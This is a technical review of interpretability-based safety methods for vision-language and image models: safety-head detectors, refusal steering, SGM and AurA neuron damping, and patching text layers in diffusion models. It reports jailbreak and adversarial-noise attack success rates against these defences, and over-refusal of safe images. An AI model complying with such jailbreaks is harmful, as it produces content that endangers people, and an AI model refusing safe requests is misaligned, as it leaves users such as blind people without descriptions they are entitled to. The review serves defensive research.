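The researchers asked five models to caption safe and unsafe images. Qwen3-VL 8B's refusal rate rose from 14.2% to 78.5% on unsafe images, and from 0.1% to 2.2% on safe ones. InternVL 3.5 8B's refusal rate on unsafe images rose from 11.2% to 70.4%, but it also refused 10.3% of safe images. Without the subtraction step, Molmo2 8B refused 99.2% of safe images. Accuracy on a general test of image understanding barely changed in four models, but fell from 50.8% to 38.2% in Qwen3.5 9B.

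These experiments are more relevant to toxic captions than Li and colleagues' experiments, because asking for a caption is harmless in itself. Steering toward refusal can evidently stop a model from captioning an unsafe picture, and so from writing an obscene caption. But the user then gets no description, which is a poor result for a journalist cataloguing war photographs or a blind person who wants to know what a picture shows.

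## Safety heads: using attention heads to detect harmful requests

Some attention heads in a vision-language model produce clearly different outputs for harmful and harmless requests, even when the model goes on to answer both. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls these safety heads and uses them, without editing them, to detect harmful requests before the model starts its answer. In the most vulnerable models, the detector cut the attack success rate from over 80% to between 1% and 5%.

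### Finding heads with two examples

The search begins with a linear probe for every head in the language model. The probe's input is $z$, the head's mixture of value vectors, at the last position of the prompt, just before the model produces its first output token:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta^\top z)$$

The harmful examples come from MM-SafetyBench. In one, the picture contains the words "illegal online gambling operation" and the text is a request for steps to perform the activity shown. For harmless examples, the researchers used questions and pictures that another group generated in a similar way, on similar topics such as health, finance and politics.

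When trained on 10% of the data, probes on more than half of the heads were over 80% accurate. (These probes were trained on requests with images, unlike the text-trained probes that failed in the tests for Internal Activation Revision.) Too many heads passed 80% to identify the best ones, so the researchers gradually cut the training data to 0.1%, or about two examples. Accuracy then fell below 80% for most heads but stayed above it for a few. The same heads kept doing well over 20 repetitions with different random examples.

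Training a probe on very few examples is a stricter test of how well the outputs separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe trained on many examples can combine many faint differences, but one trained on a single harmful and a single harmless example must rely on the difference between two outputs. That difference also reflects the topics, the pictures and anything else that sets the two requests apart. The probe will work on other requests only if the gap between harmful and harmless ones is large compared with this other variation.

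Suppose a head's output consists of 128 numbers, each varying randomly between requests with a standard deviation of 1. The average outputs for harmful and harmless requests are 10 apart in one head and 4 apart in another. With unlimited data, the best probe would be almost perfect for the first head and about 98% accurate for the second. A probe trained on one example of each kind, with its boundary halfway between them, would still be about 98% accurate for the first head, but only about 65% accurate for the second.

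However, a large gap does not necessarily reflect harm. If the harmful pictures all shared a distinctive look, a head that responded to that look would also pass the test.

### From heads to a detector

In the full procedure, the search starts with one harmful and one harmless example and adds more until the average accuracy of the best $k$ heads passes a threshold. One or two pairs are usually enough. The detector then joins the outputs of these heads into one long vector and applies a logistic regression, which learns from a larger training set:

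$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(w^\top [z_1; z_2; \dots; z_k] + b\big)$$

With 32 heads of 128 numbers each, the joined vector has 4,096 entries. The language model computes all of them anyway while processing the prompt.

Zheng and colleagues use the detector's result to add a note to the prompt and then restart the response, although automatically refusing flagged requests would be simpler. For a flagged request, they use the note to warn the model that the input is unsafe and tell it to reply with a fixed refusal. For any other request, they tell the model that the input has passed a safety check and ask for a thorough answer. They chose this design to limit needless refusals, but if the detector misses a harmful request, the added reassurance may make the model more willing to answer it.

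### Attack success, false alarms and cost

The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered, without and with the detector. The last two columns are for AdaShield, the defence that adds a warning prompt.

| Benchmark | Model | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful: AdaShield | Harmless: AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.2 → 3.6 | 94.9 → 90.0 | 14.8 | 66.9 |
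| MM-SafetyBench | MiniGPT4-7B | 77.7 → 4.8 | 93.4 → 91.6 | 8.6 | 57.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Qwen-VL-Chat | 91.9 → 3.5 | 97.1 → 96.5 | 3.9 | 36.7 |
| VLGuard | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.9 → 2.6 | 97.9 → 98.9 | 66.1 | 96.1 |
| VLGuard | MiniGPT4-7B | 46.4 → 1.7 | 99.1 → 99.3 | 5.0 | 80.8 |
| VLGuard | Qwen-VL-Chat | 56.8 → 1.2 | 97.9 → 97.8 | 7.7 | 95.7 |

Three of the six cases started above 80%. False alarms were rare, and the largest loss on harmless requests was about five percentage points. AdaShield also blocked most attacks on Qwen-VL-Chat, but it refused nearly two-thirds of MM-SafetyBench's harmless counterparts.

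Zheng and colleagues identified refusals by keywords, and their list includes phrases such as "It's important to note". An answer containing one of these phrases therefore counts as a refusal, even if it is harmful or helpfully answers a harmless question. This probably affects the unprotected models most, since the protected ones use a fixed refusal.

On MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills, LLaVA's score rose from 31.7 to 32.2, MiniGPT4's fell from 26.3 to 25.3, and Qwen-VL-Chat's stayed at 47.9. The detector takes about 0.07 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, which is 61 times faster than the detection step of ECSO, a defence in which the model reviews its own answer. On MM-SafetyBench, the whole system ran faster than the unprotected model because refusals are short. On ordinary requests it should be slightly slower, since the model must process the prompt a second time.

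### What the detector recognises

A detector trained on MM-SafetyBench classified 88.6% of VLGuard requests correctly, about ten points below one trained on VLGuard. Transfer worked best with roughly 16 to 40 heads. Adding more heads kept improving accuracy on MM-SafetyBench but reduced it on VLGuard, presumably because the extra heads picked up peculiarities of MM-SafetyBench. Randomly chosen heads transferred much worse, which shows that the choice of heads matters. Internal Activation Revision has no control showing this.

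But MM-SafetyBench may be too easy a test. A classifier trained on the image encoder alone, which never receives the question, reached up to 94.0% accuracy, against 95.4% for the safety heads. The harmful and harmless pictures evidently look different. On VLGuard, this classifier scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing, probably because the test pairs the same photographs with both harmless and harmful questions. That makes the safety heads' 98.4% on VLGuard more convincing, though the harm in that test is mostly in the text.

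The detector also handled pictures with adversarial noise, which an attacker adds to make a model comply. On one set of pictures with noise designed to draw out derogatory text, the attack success rate on LLaVA fell from 66.2% to 1.3%. A detector trained on these pictures cut the success rate of another noise attack from 65.1% to 7.3%. However, the dataset pairs each altered picture with its original. If the detector learned from those pairs, it may have learned to recognise noise.

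Probes on text-only models have often relied on such shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on questions from familiar datasets. On HarmBench, an unfamiliar set of harmful requests, the accuracy of a probe for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0%. The probes also flagged as harmful most requests in which GPT-4o had replaced the harmful words but kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. When asked directly whether the requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time, so the information was available but the probes had not learned to use it. Those probes used the whole residual stream. Selecting heads with two examples may avoid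 some of this problem, but only tests on unfamiliar data can show whether it does.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) runs a harder test of this kind on vision-language models, using the residual stream at selected layers. The test includes types of attack that were not in the detectors' training data, and text and image requests from varied sources. Depending on the layer and method, the detectors caught about 94% to 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10% to 25% of harmless requests.

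Even the lower figure would be a serious problem, because most real requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a detector catches 94% of those and flags 10% of the rest. It will stop 94 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more harmful requests.

### The number of safety heads and the refusal rate

Zheng and colleagues also counted safety heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B under three conditions. In the first, LLaVA received harmful requests as text only. In the second it received them with images, and both the number of safety heads and the refusal rate fell, the latter by 24%. The third was a version of LLaVA with additional safety training on VLGuard. It had more safety heads, and its refusal rate was 81.3%, up from 41.9%. (The main results imply a refusal rate of only about 13% for ordinary LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench.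 The paper does not explain the difference.)

The researchers conclude that images break some of the model's "shields" and that safety training restores them. They also report that disabling safety heads makes models refuse less often, a result repeated in later work on a method called Self-Aware Safety Augmentation. This is evidence that the heads play a causal role, but the change in their number could still be a by-product of something else. The comparison covers only three conditions, and safety training changes much of the model at once. Moving from text to images also changes how the request expresses harm. A probe can detect a harmful word more easily than a harmful detail in a picture, even if the model's safety mechanisms are unaffected.

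*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that in the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention on text tokens, while harmful visual details received 3.0% of the attention on image tokens. This gap may help explain why images weaken refusal, but the two shares are not directly comparable. An image has hundreds of tokens, so a small detail would get a small share even if attention were spread evenly.

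Frequent refusal could also cause a model to have more safety heads, rather than result from them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that in text-only models, activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the formatting tokens that follow cluster by whether the model refuses. Zheng and colleagues took their activations from the very end of the prompt, so some safety heads may carry a decision to refuse that the model has already made.

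This explanation is incomplete, because LLaVA answered 87% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench, yet the detector classified 95% of requests correctly. The heads must therefore carry information about harm, or at least about the pictures, that the model does not use to refuse requests.

### Self-Aware Safety Augmentation

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* that this gap exists because the model checks for harm before it has properly understood the request. Their evidence comes from MiniGPT-v2-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B.

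To choose safety heads, they find the main direction of a model's final-layer activations on 100 harmful requests that it refuses, then measure how far this direction rotates when each head is removed. They discard heads that rank just as highly on 100 harmless questions about photographs. The remaining top heads were mostly in early layers. In MiniGPT-v2, however, harmful and harmless inputs formed clearly separate clusters only around layer 15, and mixed again in later layers.

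The method therefore uses a middle layer to change an earlier one. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2 it projects the vector at layer 13, $H_s$, onto the vector at layer 15, $H_f$, separately at each token position:

$$H_s \leftarrow \frac{H_s \cdot H_f}{\|H_f\|^2}\, H_f$$

In Qwen-VL it does the same with layers 17 and 18. If $H_s = (4,0)$ and $H_f = (1,1)$, the new vector is $\tfrac{4}{2}(1,1) = (2,2)$. The result is always a rescaled copy of the later vector, so layer 13 contributes only a scale factor. The model has to reach layer 15 before it can compute the change to layer 13, so it presumably runs the layers in between twice. The edit changes the whole layer, not just the safety heads.

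Finally, a logistic regression on the model's output scores estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the system refuses if this is above 0.5. The researchers trained the regression on 180 harmful and 150 harmless examples. In the table, the first three columns are attack success rates and the last two are scores on harmless tasks.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench | VLGuard | FigStep | MM-Vet | ScienceQA |
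|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | 98.9 → 1.3 | 93.4 → 9.9 | 99.4 → 0.0 | 19.7 → 17.2 | 59.8 → 59.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.9 → 0.6 | 93.4 → 5.3 | 95.2 → 0.0 | 21.1 → 20.3 | 75.3 → 75.3 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 91.5 → 0.1 | 61.9 → 5.8 | 94.0 → 0.0 | 29.8 → 28.2 | 76.1 → 76.1 |

Much of this success comes from the classifier. A linear probe without the projection recognised at least 97% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench and 95% of those in FigStep. The projection helped more on VLGuard, where it raised accuracy for LLaVA from 59.2% to 94.4%, and it reduced false alarms on MM-Vet. Changing layer 12 or 14 of LLaVA instead of layer 13 lowered overall accuracy only from 98.5% to 97.7%, so there is only weak evidence that the location of the safety heads explains the gain.

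The method did less well when D'Incà and colleagues tested it on newer models as a baseline for their own method. They evaluated both methods on the same captioning task and test of image understanding (MMMU).

| Model | Safe images refused | Unsafe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 71.1 | 18.2 → 90.0 | 39.8 → 39.4 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 15.2 | 0.2 → 64.2 | 50.1 → 48.2 |
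| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 → 4.9 | 11.2 → 60.2 | 51.3 → 41.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.5 | 14.2 → 20.1 | 50.8 → 49.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 13.7 | 22.9 → 65.1 | 50.8 → 30.8 |

Gemma 3 refused to caption most safe images, while Qwen3-VL captioned four-fifths of the unsafe ones. On HADES, a set of jailbreak attempts with harmful images and instructions, all five models refused more than 90% of the time. The classifier's training data included jailbreak examples, so it seems to detect such attacks much better than harmful content in general.

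### Where the heads are

The two methods don't clearly agree on where safety heads are. Wanying Wang and colleagues place them mainly in early layers. Zheng and colleagues don't single out any layers, and with ample training data, their probes were accurate on heads throughout the model. Both groups studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, so it would be easy to check whether they selected the same heads.

There is little reason to expect a probe and the influence score to pick out closely matching sets of heads. A probe finds heads whose output differs between harmful and harmless requests, including late heads that only relay an earlier decision. The influence score measures how much a head changes the final layer. It may favour early heads regardless of their function, because they affect every later layer.

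In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) describe two kinds of attention head in text-only models whose separate roles could account for both results. They compared prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model". Detection heads, which pay more attention to the harmful word, were mostly in early and middle layers. Refusal heads, which push the response toward refusing, were in late layers. When the researchers swapped only the detection heads' outputs between harmful and harmless prompts, the refusal heads' contribution changed substantially in five of six models. In Llama 3 8B the effect was much weaker, and close to zero in one direction. Nobody appears to have tested whether these heads work the same way when the harmful content is in a picture.

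### Detecting requests and suppressing words

Head Pursuit inverts attention heads because their output promotes toxic words. Safety heads should instead be preserved, since a model refuses less often without them. Zheng and colleagues read the outputs of safety heads without editing the heads, and Self-Aware Safety Augmentation tries to give better information to the layers that contain them.

Chu and colleagues doubled the output of the selected detection and refusal heads, and in some models also amplified certain MLP neurons. Mistral-7B's rate of safe responses rose from 36% to 62% under an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to each harmful request. But its refusal rate on harmless questions that sound risky also rose, from 31.6% to 48.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of such changes as marginal.

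None of these methods removes toxic words from the answers the model gives. A good detector should flag a request for a slogan to go with a racist meme. But the toxic captions in ToViLaG came from ordinary captioning, so even a perfect detector of harmful requests would leave most of that problem unsolved.

Safety heads and toxic heads might also overlap. A head that responds to harmful requests may write words such as "illegal" or "harmful" to the residual stream, and Head Pursuit could select that head if the list of toxic words is too broad. Inverting it might make the model more polite but also more willing to give burglary instructions. Anyone who inverts toxic heads should therefore measure refusal of harmful requests as well as toxicity.

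## SGM: damping neurons instead of attention heads

SGM reduces toxic text from vision-language models by weakening neurons in their MLP layers and leaves the attention heads unedited. Its developers asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe pictures in deliberately offensive language and had GPT-4 judge the descriptions. In the latest version of their paper, the share judged harmful fell from 45.0% to 4.5%, and the edited model almost never refused. This seems to be the most direct published test of whether an internal edit can make a vision-language model write less toxic text.

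SGM is much less selective than edits to a few attention heads. It changes most of the candidate neurons, though many only slightly.

### Scoring a neuron

SGM extends AurA, a method for text-only models that Suau, Delobelle and colleagues introduced in *Whispering Experts* (2024). AurA treats every neuron as a possible detector of toxic text. The researchers ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments and recorded each neuron's highest activation in each comment. For neuron $m$ and comment $i$, with $t$ running over the tokens, this peak is

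$$z_m^i = \max_t z_{m,t}^i$$

They then measured how well the peaks separate the two groups, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text produces a higher peak than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a neuron peaks at 6 and 3 on two toxic comments, and at 4 and 1 on two non-toxic ones. The toxic comment has the higher peak in three of the four possible pairs of a toxic and a non-toxic comment, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the neuron tends to peak higher on non-toxic text.

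AurA multiplies the neuron's activation by a factor that depends on this score:

$$\alpha_m = 1 - 2(\mathrm{AUROC}_m - 0.5) = 2(1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_m)$$

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 gets a factor of 0.4, so it keeps 40% of its activation. At 0.5 the factor is 1 and nothing changes. At 0.4 the factor would be 1.2, which would amplify the neuron. AurA avoids this by editing only neurons that score above 0.5.

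As with inference-time intervention, a developer can build SGM's edit permanently into the model, in this case by rescaling one row of a weight matrix and one bias term for each damped neuron.

AUROC depends only on the order of the peaks, not on how far apart they are or what the neuron writes to the residual stream. A high AUROC, like high probe accuracy, may therefore mean only that the neuron responds to toxic text, not that it helps produce it.

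### Why AurA doesn't switch neurons off

In the text-only model MPT-7B, setting every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6 to over 1,000. Zeroing a smaller, carefully chosen set did little damage but lowered toxicity only from 0.333 to 0.290. Halving the activations of a well-chosen set cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3, but Suau and colleagues had to search for both the number of neurons and the strength of the damping. AurA needs no such search, and it lowered toxicity to 0.187 while raising perplexity by only 0.34.

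The researchers also damped random sets of neurons in MPT-7B. Perplexity got worse and toxicity hardly changed, so the selected neurons matter for toxic output in that model.

AurA reduced toxicity most in Mistral-7B, from 0.380 to 0.173. But zeroing a tuned set of neurons lowered it further, to 0.103, with a slightly smaller rise in perplexity. Zeroing also reduced toxicity more than AurA did in Llama 2, although scores on common-sense reasoning tests fell by about four points. Suau and colleagues suggest that the design of the MLP layers in these two models may explain why zeroing reduced toxicity more. LLaVA-1.5's language model shares that design, so AurA's formula may not be the best choice for it.

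A later test of AurA, in *Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. AurA reduced Llama 2's share of toxic output from 11.1% to 3.6% but tripled the model's perplexity, from 6.2 to 19.3. In Mistral, it lowered the toxic share only from 9.9% to 6.8%.

### From text to images

SGM applies the same formula to a vision-language model but computes the scores from images paired with toxic and non-toxic descriptions. It edits only the layers that process visual and text tokens together. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are all 32 layers of the language model, so the image encoder stays unchanged.

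What SGM counts as a neuron is broader than usual. Each MLP layer in LLaVA's language model uses three matrices. Leaving out normalisation, the layer turns the stream $h$ into

$$m = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,h\big)$$

where SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. An ordinary neuron is one entry of the vector in the large brackets. SGM scores and damps the outputs of all three matrices separately. That gives 11,008 outputs each for the gate and up matrices and 4,096 for the down matrix, or 835,584 across the 32 layers.

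The damping can therefore compound. If a neuron's gate and up outputs both have an AUROC of 0.75, SGM halves both, and when the gate value is positive, the neuron's activation falls to a quarter of its original value or less. SGM then separately damps the down matrix's output, which is what the whole layer adds to the residual stream.

SGM applies the factors while the model runs, without changing its stored weights, so a user can switch the edit on and off. In one example, the unedited model describes a caged puppy with several obscenities. With SGM on, it refers to a "difficult situation" instead, and the obscenities return when SGM is switched off.

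### Toxic descriptions and their rewrites

The developers built a dataset called MM-TOXIC-QA to compute the scores. They used pictures on 13 topics from MM-SafetyBench and the pictures attached to the least safe examples in BeaverTails-V, a larger collection with human safety ratings.

The developers discarded the original questions and had models describe each picture using profanity, insults or threats. For the MM-SafetyBench pictures, several models voted on the responses. GPT-4 then rewrote each toxic response into a harmless one, with instructions to keep the meaning and format close to the original. The labels therefore come mainly from how the developers made the data, with the original response labelled toxic and the rewrite labelled non-toxic. People also helped label the BeaverTails-V examples in a further round.

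This produced 1,180 toxic and 1,180 non-toxic responses for MM-SafetyBench pictures, and 982 of each for BeaverTails-V pictures. The developers kept about 30% of the MM-SafetyBench data for testing.

The two responses in a pair share a picture, so a neuron can't get a high score just by detecting nudity or blood. However, GPT-4 wrote only the non-toxic responses, and some neurons may pick up differences between its style and the other models'. A longer response also gives a neuron more chances to reach a high peak, so if the toxic responses tend to be longer than the rewrites, many neurons will score above 0.5 for that reason alone.

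The test also resembles the data used to make the edit. Both use pictures from MM-SafetyBench and the same kind of instruction to be offensive. Good results show that SGM can suppress offensive writing that a prompt asks for, on new pictures from a familiar source. They are weaker evidence that it can prevent obscene captions nobody asked for, which were the problem in ToViLaG.

### Harmful descriptions before and after

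The three kinds of image in MM-SafetyBench are generated pictures, images that contain only text, and generated pictures with text added. The table shows the harmful rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is the percentage of its responses that GPT-4 judged unsafe. The last column shows results for SGM combined with ECSO, the prompt-based defence in which a model reviews its own answer.

| Version of the paper | Image | Unedited | SGM | SGM with ECSO |
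|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Picture | 59.0 | 10.2 | 2.5 |
| February 2026 | Picture and text | 50.9 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| February 2026 | Text only | 34.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Later revision | Picture | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Later revision | Picture and text | 44 | 6 | 4 |

The main result in the February abstract is for the combined system, so it makes SGM look stronger than it was on its own. The fall from 45.0% to 4.5% in the revised abstract is for SGM alone, averaged over the two kinds of picture.

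In the combined system, the unedited model answers first and then checks its answer for harm. If the answer seems unsafe, the system captions the picture and writes a safe answer from the caption. Otherwise, the SGM-edited model produces the final response. In the February version of the paper, adding this checking and captioning removed most of the harm that SGM had missed, but in the revision it made little difference.

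Results for individual topics changed even more between versions. In the February version, SGM cut the harmful rate for hate speech from 59.2% to 16.3%, but the rate for sexual content only from 67.0% to 51.5%. The edit seemed to work much better on abuse than on sexual descriptions, which can be explicit without insults or slurs. When the images contained only text, though, the rate for sexual content fell from 36.4% to zero. In the revision, SGM cut the rate for sexual content in pictures from 64% to 8%.

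The revised test set has 313 examples, or about 25 per topic, so one response changes a topic's rate by around four percentage points, which is too little to explain the difference between 51.5% and 8%. The results evidently depend heavily on how the developers set up the edit or the evaluation, and the figures for single topics are less reliable than the overall reduction.

The results also depend on which release of LLaVA-1.5-7B is tested. In the earlier results for pictures with text, the original release had a harmful rate of 39.8%, compared with 50.9% for the Hugging Face conversion of the same model. ECSO alone had a lower harmful rate than SGM on the original release (5.8% vs. 8.2%) but a higher one on the conversion (22.5% vs. 10.5%).

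#### Less toxic without refusing

SGM differs most clearly from the methods that steer toward refusal in that the edited model rarely refuses. In the revised tests, LLaVA refused 0.2% of requests with SGM, 0.6% without it, and 40.7% with ECSO. SGM therefore lowers the harmful rate by changing the content of the model's answers.

GPT-4's verdicts are an imperfect measure of toxic wording. It was told only to judge whether an answer contains unsafe content, and its two worked examples concern smuggling goods and buying illegal drugs, so it might judge a crude but otherwise harmless description safe. The developers therefore also scored the responses with Perspective API, and SGM's had the lowest average toxicity of the methods they compared. Three human annotators, using the same criteria as MM-SafetyBench, found slightly more harmful responses than GPT-4 did but ranked the methods similarly.

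Some of the less toxic descriptions may be inaccurate. In one example, the unedited model insults a tiger and the edited one calls it fearless and strong, which is a harmless change. But when a picture contains a toxic slogan, the edited model may mislead a content moderator by writing about peace and equality instead.

### Capability and fluency

The developers tested four edited models on MM-Vet, the general test of visual skills, and had three annotators rate the fluency of 50 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 10.

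| Model | MM-Vet: unedited | MM-Vet: SGM | Fluency: unedited | Fluency: SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1 | 23.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 25.7 | 24.8 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 32.8 | 33.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 26.1 | 24.2 | 7.4 | 7.3 |

These losses are small for an edit that changes so many neurons. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell further, from 18.6 to 15.7, on the part of MM-Vet that tests reading text in images. The fluency ratings suggest that the output stayed grammatical and readable, but the annotators were told to ignore factual errors, so a fluent description that gave the wrong slogan would still get a high rating.

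The developers also tried AurA factors computed from text alone on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a kind of test that Head Pursuit still lacks. The text-derived edit matched SGM's average harmful rate of 6%, but 161 of its 313 responses were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 for SGM, and its median response length was 23 tokens instead of 88. It also kept only 79% of the model's MM-Vet score, while SGM kept about 93%.

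The neurons that AurA selects with text may well contribute to toxic descriptions of images too. But a 23-token response has little room for harmful content, so some of the apparent benefit probably comes from the model writing less. At least for LLaVA, using examples with images made the edit considerably less damaging.

### A few toxic neurons, or most of them?

At a threshold of 0.5, SGM changed more than 72% of the neurons it considered in LLaVA-1.5-7B, or about 600,000 neurons if that share covers the outputs of all three matrices. By comparison, Head Pursuit's largest toxicity edit changed 32 of Mistral's 1,024 heads.

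The edit is weaker than the 72% figure suggests, because a neuron with an AUROC of 0.51 keeps 98% of its activation. The threshold of 0.5 is also very easy to pass, since sampling noise would put about half of the neurons slightly above it even if none were related to toxicity.

Shaik and colleagues criticise AurA's threshold for this reason. In the four English-language models they examined, 11% to 23% of neurons scored above 0.5, but only 4% to 9% scored above 0.55. They conclude that most of AurA's "expert" neurons are barely distinguishable from chance. Noise alone would put half of all neurons above 0.5, so something must push most neurons' scores down together. The non-toxic comments may have been longer, which would have given the neurons more chances to reach a high peak.

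A similar effect in the other direction could explain why so many of LLaVA's neurons pass. The SGM paper instead suggests that combining image and text features makes a model more prone to toxicity. One test would be to score the neurons again with toxic and non-toxic descriptions of equal length, then compare responses with and without the picture.

The two versions of the paper differ on the best threshold. In the February version, 0.4 worked best. At that threshold, SGM also edits neurons that score between 0.4 and 0.5, amplifying them by up to 20%. This could plausibly help, since these neurons tend to peak higher on the harmless rewrites. According to the revision, which uses 0.5 throughout, amplifying them can raise the harmful rate.

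In both settings, the results fit better with many neurons each contributing a little to LLaVA's toxic descriptions than with a few toxic neurons being responsible. If a few were responsible, a much higher threshold should have kept most of the benefit while leaving nearly all the other neurons alone. A small group might still account for most of the benefit, because the damping is strongest for the best detectors. Damping only the top 1% would test this, and shuffling the damping factors among neurons would show how much the selection matters.

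Shaik and colleagues also argue that AurA does not distinguish neurons that detect toxicity from those that generate it. Their method, EigenShift, edits the unembedding matrix instead of the neurons. It breaks the matrix into separate directions, finds those most active just before a text-only model writes a toxic token, and weakens them. In Llama 2, this lowered the toxic share from 11.1% to 4.7%, a smaller reduction than AurA's, but perplexity rose only to 9.8. In Mistral, it reduced toxicity more than AurA did but also raised perplexity more.

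### What SGM leaves out

SGM's developers acknowledge that they tested mainly explicit toxicity, using one safety benchmark and one general benchmark, and that GPT-4's judgments may be systematically biased. They have little evidence on implicit bias or misinformation. They also note that a low refusal rate doesn't show how the edited model handles harmless discussion of sensitive subjects. For example, someone who asks what a racist cartoon means needs an answer that names the stereotype, and an edit that softens abusive language could soften that answer too.

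Like AurA, SGM does not edit attention heads, and it leaves them for future work. It affects what the heads copy from an image only indirectly, by changing what they receive from earlier MLP layers. Researchers have used the same AUROC-based damping in image generators, but finding out whether neurons or heads are the better target in LLaVA would require comparing edits to both in the same model on the same images.

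## Image generators: editing the attention layers that draw offensive text

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written prompt, the reverse of what a vision-language model does. Many can now draw legible words, including offensive ones, on signs, shirts and book covers. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) gave a harmless prompt to one to three attention layers, which left almost no measurable toxicity in the drawn text. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) instead damped units inside the attention layers, much as SGM does in MLP layers, but this damaged harmless words about as much as offensive ones.

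### From a prompt to a picture

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder such as CLIP first turns the prompt into a set of vectors, $e$. Attention layers then bring the prompt into the picture. If $h$ holds the vectors for the regions of the unfinished image, a layer computes

$$Q = hW^Q, \qquad K = eW^K, \qquad V = eW^V$$

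$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The queries come from the image and the keys and values from the prompt, so each region receives a weighted mixture of the prompt's value vectors. The region that will become a sign, for example, may draw heavily on the word that belongs on it. This is cross-attention. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX use joint attention, which processes text and image vectors as one sequence, so the text vectors also change from layer to layer.

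### Why safeguards miss written insults

Safeguards for image generators mostly target scenes of nudity or violence, so they can miss offensive text, such as a slur on a sign held by a panda. Staniszewski and colleagues observed that models tend to copy words from the prompt into the image, so filtering unsafe pictures out of the training data does not stop them from drawing offensive text.

Kumar and colleagues tested detectors on images made from prompts that each asked for an offensive word. On FLUX's images, a detector trained on unsafe scenes flagged 16% and Stable Diffusion's own safety filter flagged 46%. Reading the words with optical character recognition (OCR) and passing them to the toxicity classifier Detoxify caught 91%. On images from SDXL, an older model, the OCR method caught only 50%. Some of those misses are harmless, because SDXL spells badly and some of the slurs are illegible.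 But a small spelling mistake can also make the classifier miss a word that people still recognise.

Checking the prompt has a different weakness, because whether words are offensive can depend on the picture they appear in. "Yellow fever" names a disease in a picture of a hospital, but it can be a sexual insult next to people of a particular ethnicity.

### Finding the layers by patching

Staniszewski and colleagues looked for the layers that determine which word appears in an image. Suppose one prompt asks for a sign that says "summer" and another for a sign that says "spring". They generate the "spring" picture and store the keys and values that one layer computes from the text. They then generate the "summer" picture, replacing that layer's text keys and values with the stored ones while every other layer still uses the "summer" prompt. If the sign now says "spring", that layer controls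 the wording.

They repeated this for every cross-attention or joint-attention layer in three models and used OCR to read the text in the generated images. In SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, each layer receives the text encoder's output directly, so they could give the second prompt to just one layer. For SD3, they had to use the stored keys and values because the text vectors change from layer to layer.

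| Model | Layers that control the wording | Layers searched | Share of the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 3 | 70 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1 | 22 | 0.21% |
| SD3 | 1 | 24 | 0.23% |

In SDXL, patching three layers raised the character match with the new word from 0.19 to 0.32. The match starts above zero because unrelated words share some letters. Patching all 70 layers raised it only to 0.34 and changed the rest of the picture almost three times as much as patching three. Patching layer 55 alone raised the match only to 0.20, so the effect needed more than one layer.

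The chosen layers seem unaffected by the rest of the prompt. When the second prompt changed both the word and the setting, the picture showed the new word in the old setting. A training experiment also supports the choice of layers. Fine-tuning the three chosen layers in SDXL improved its spelling, while fine-tuning other groups of three neighbouring layers helped much less and sometimes made the spelling worse.

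### A harmless prompt for one layer

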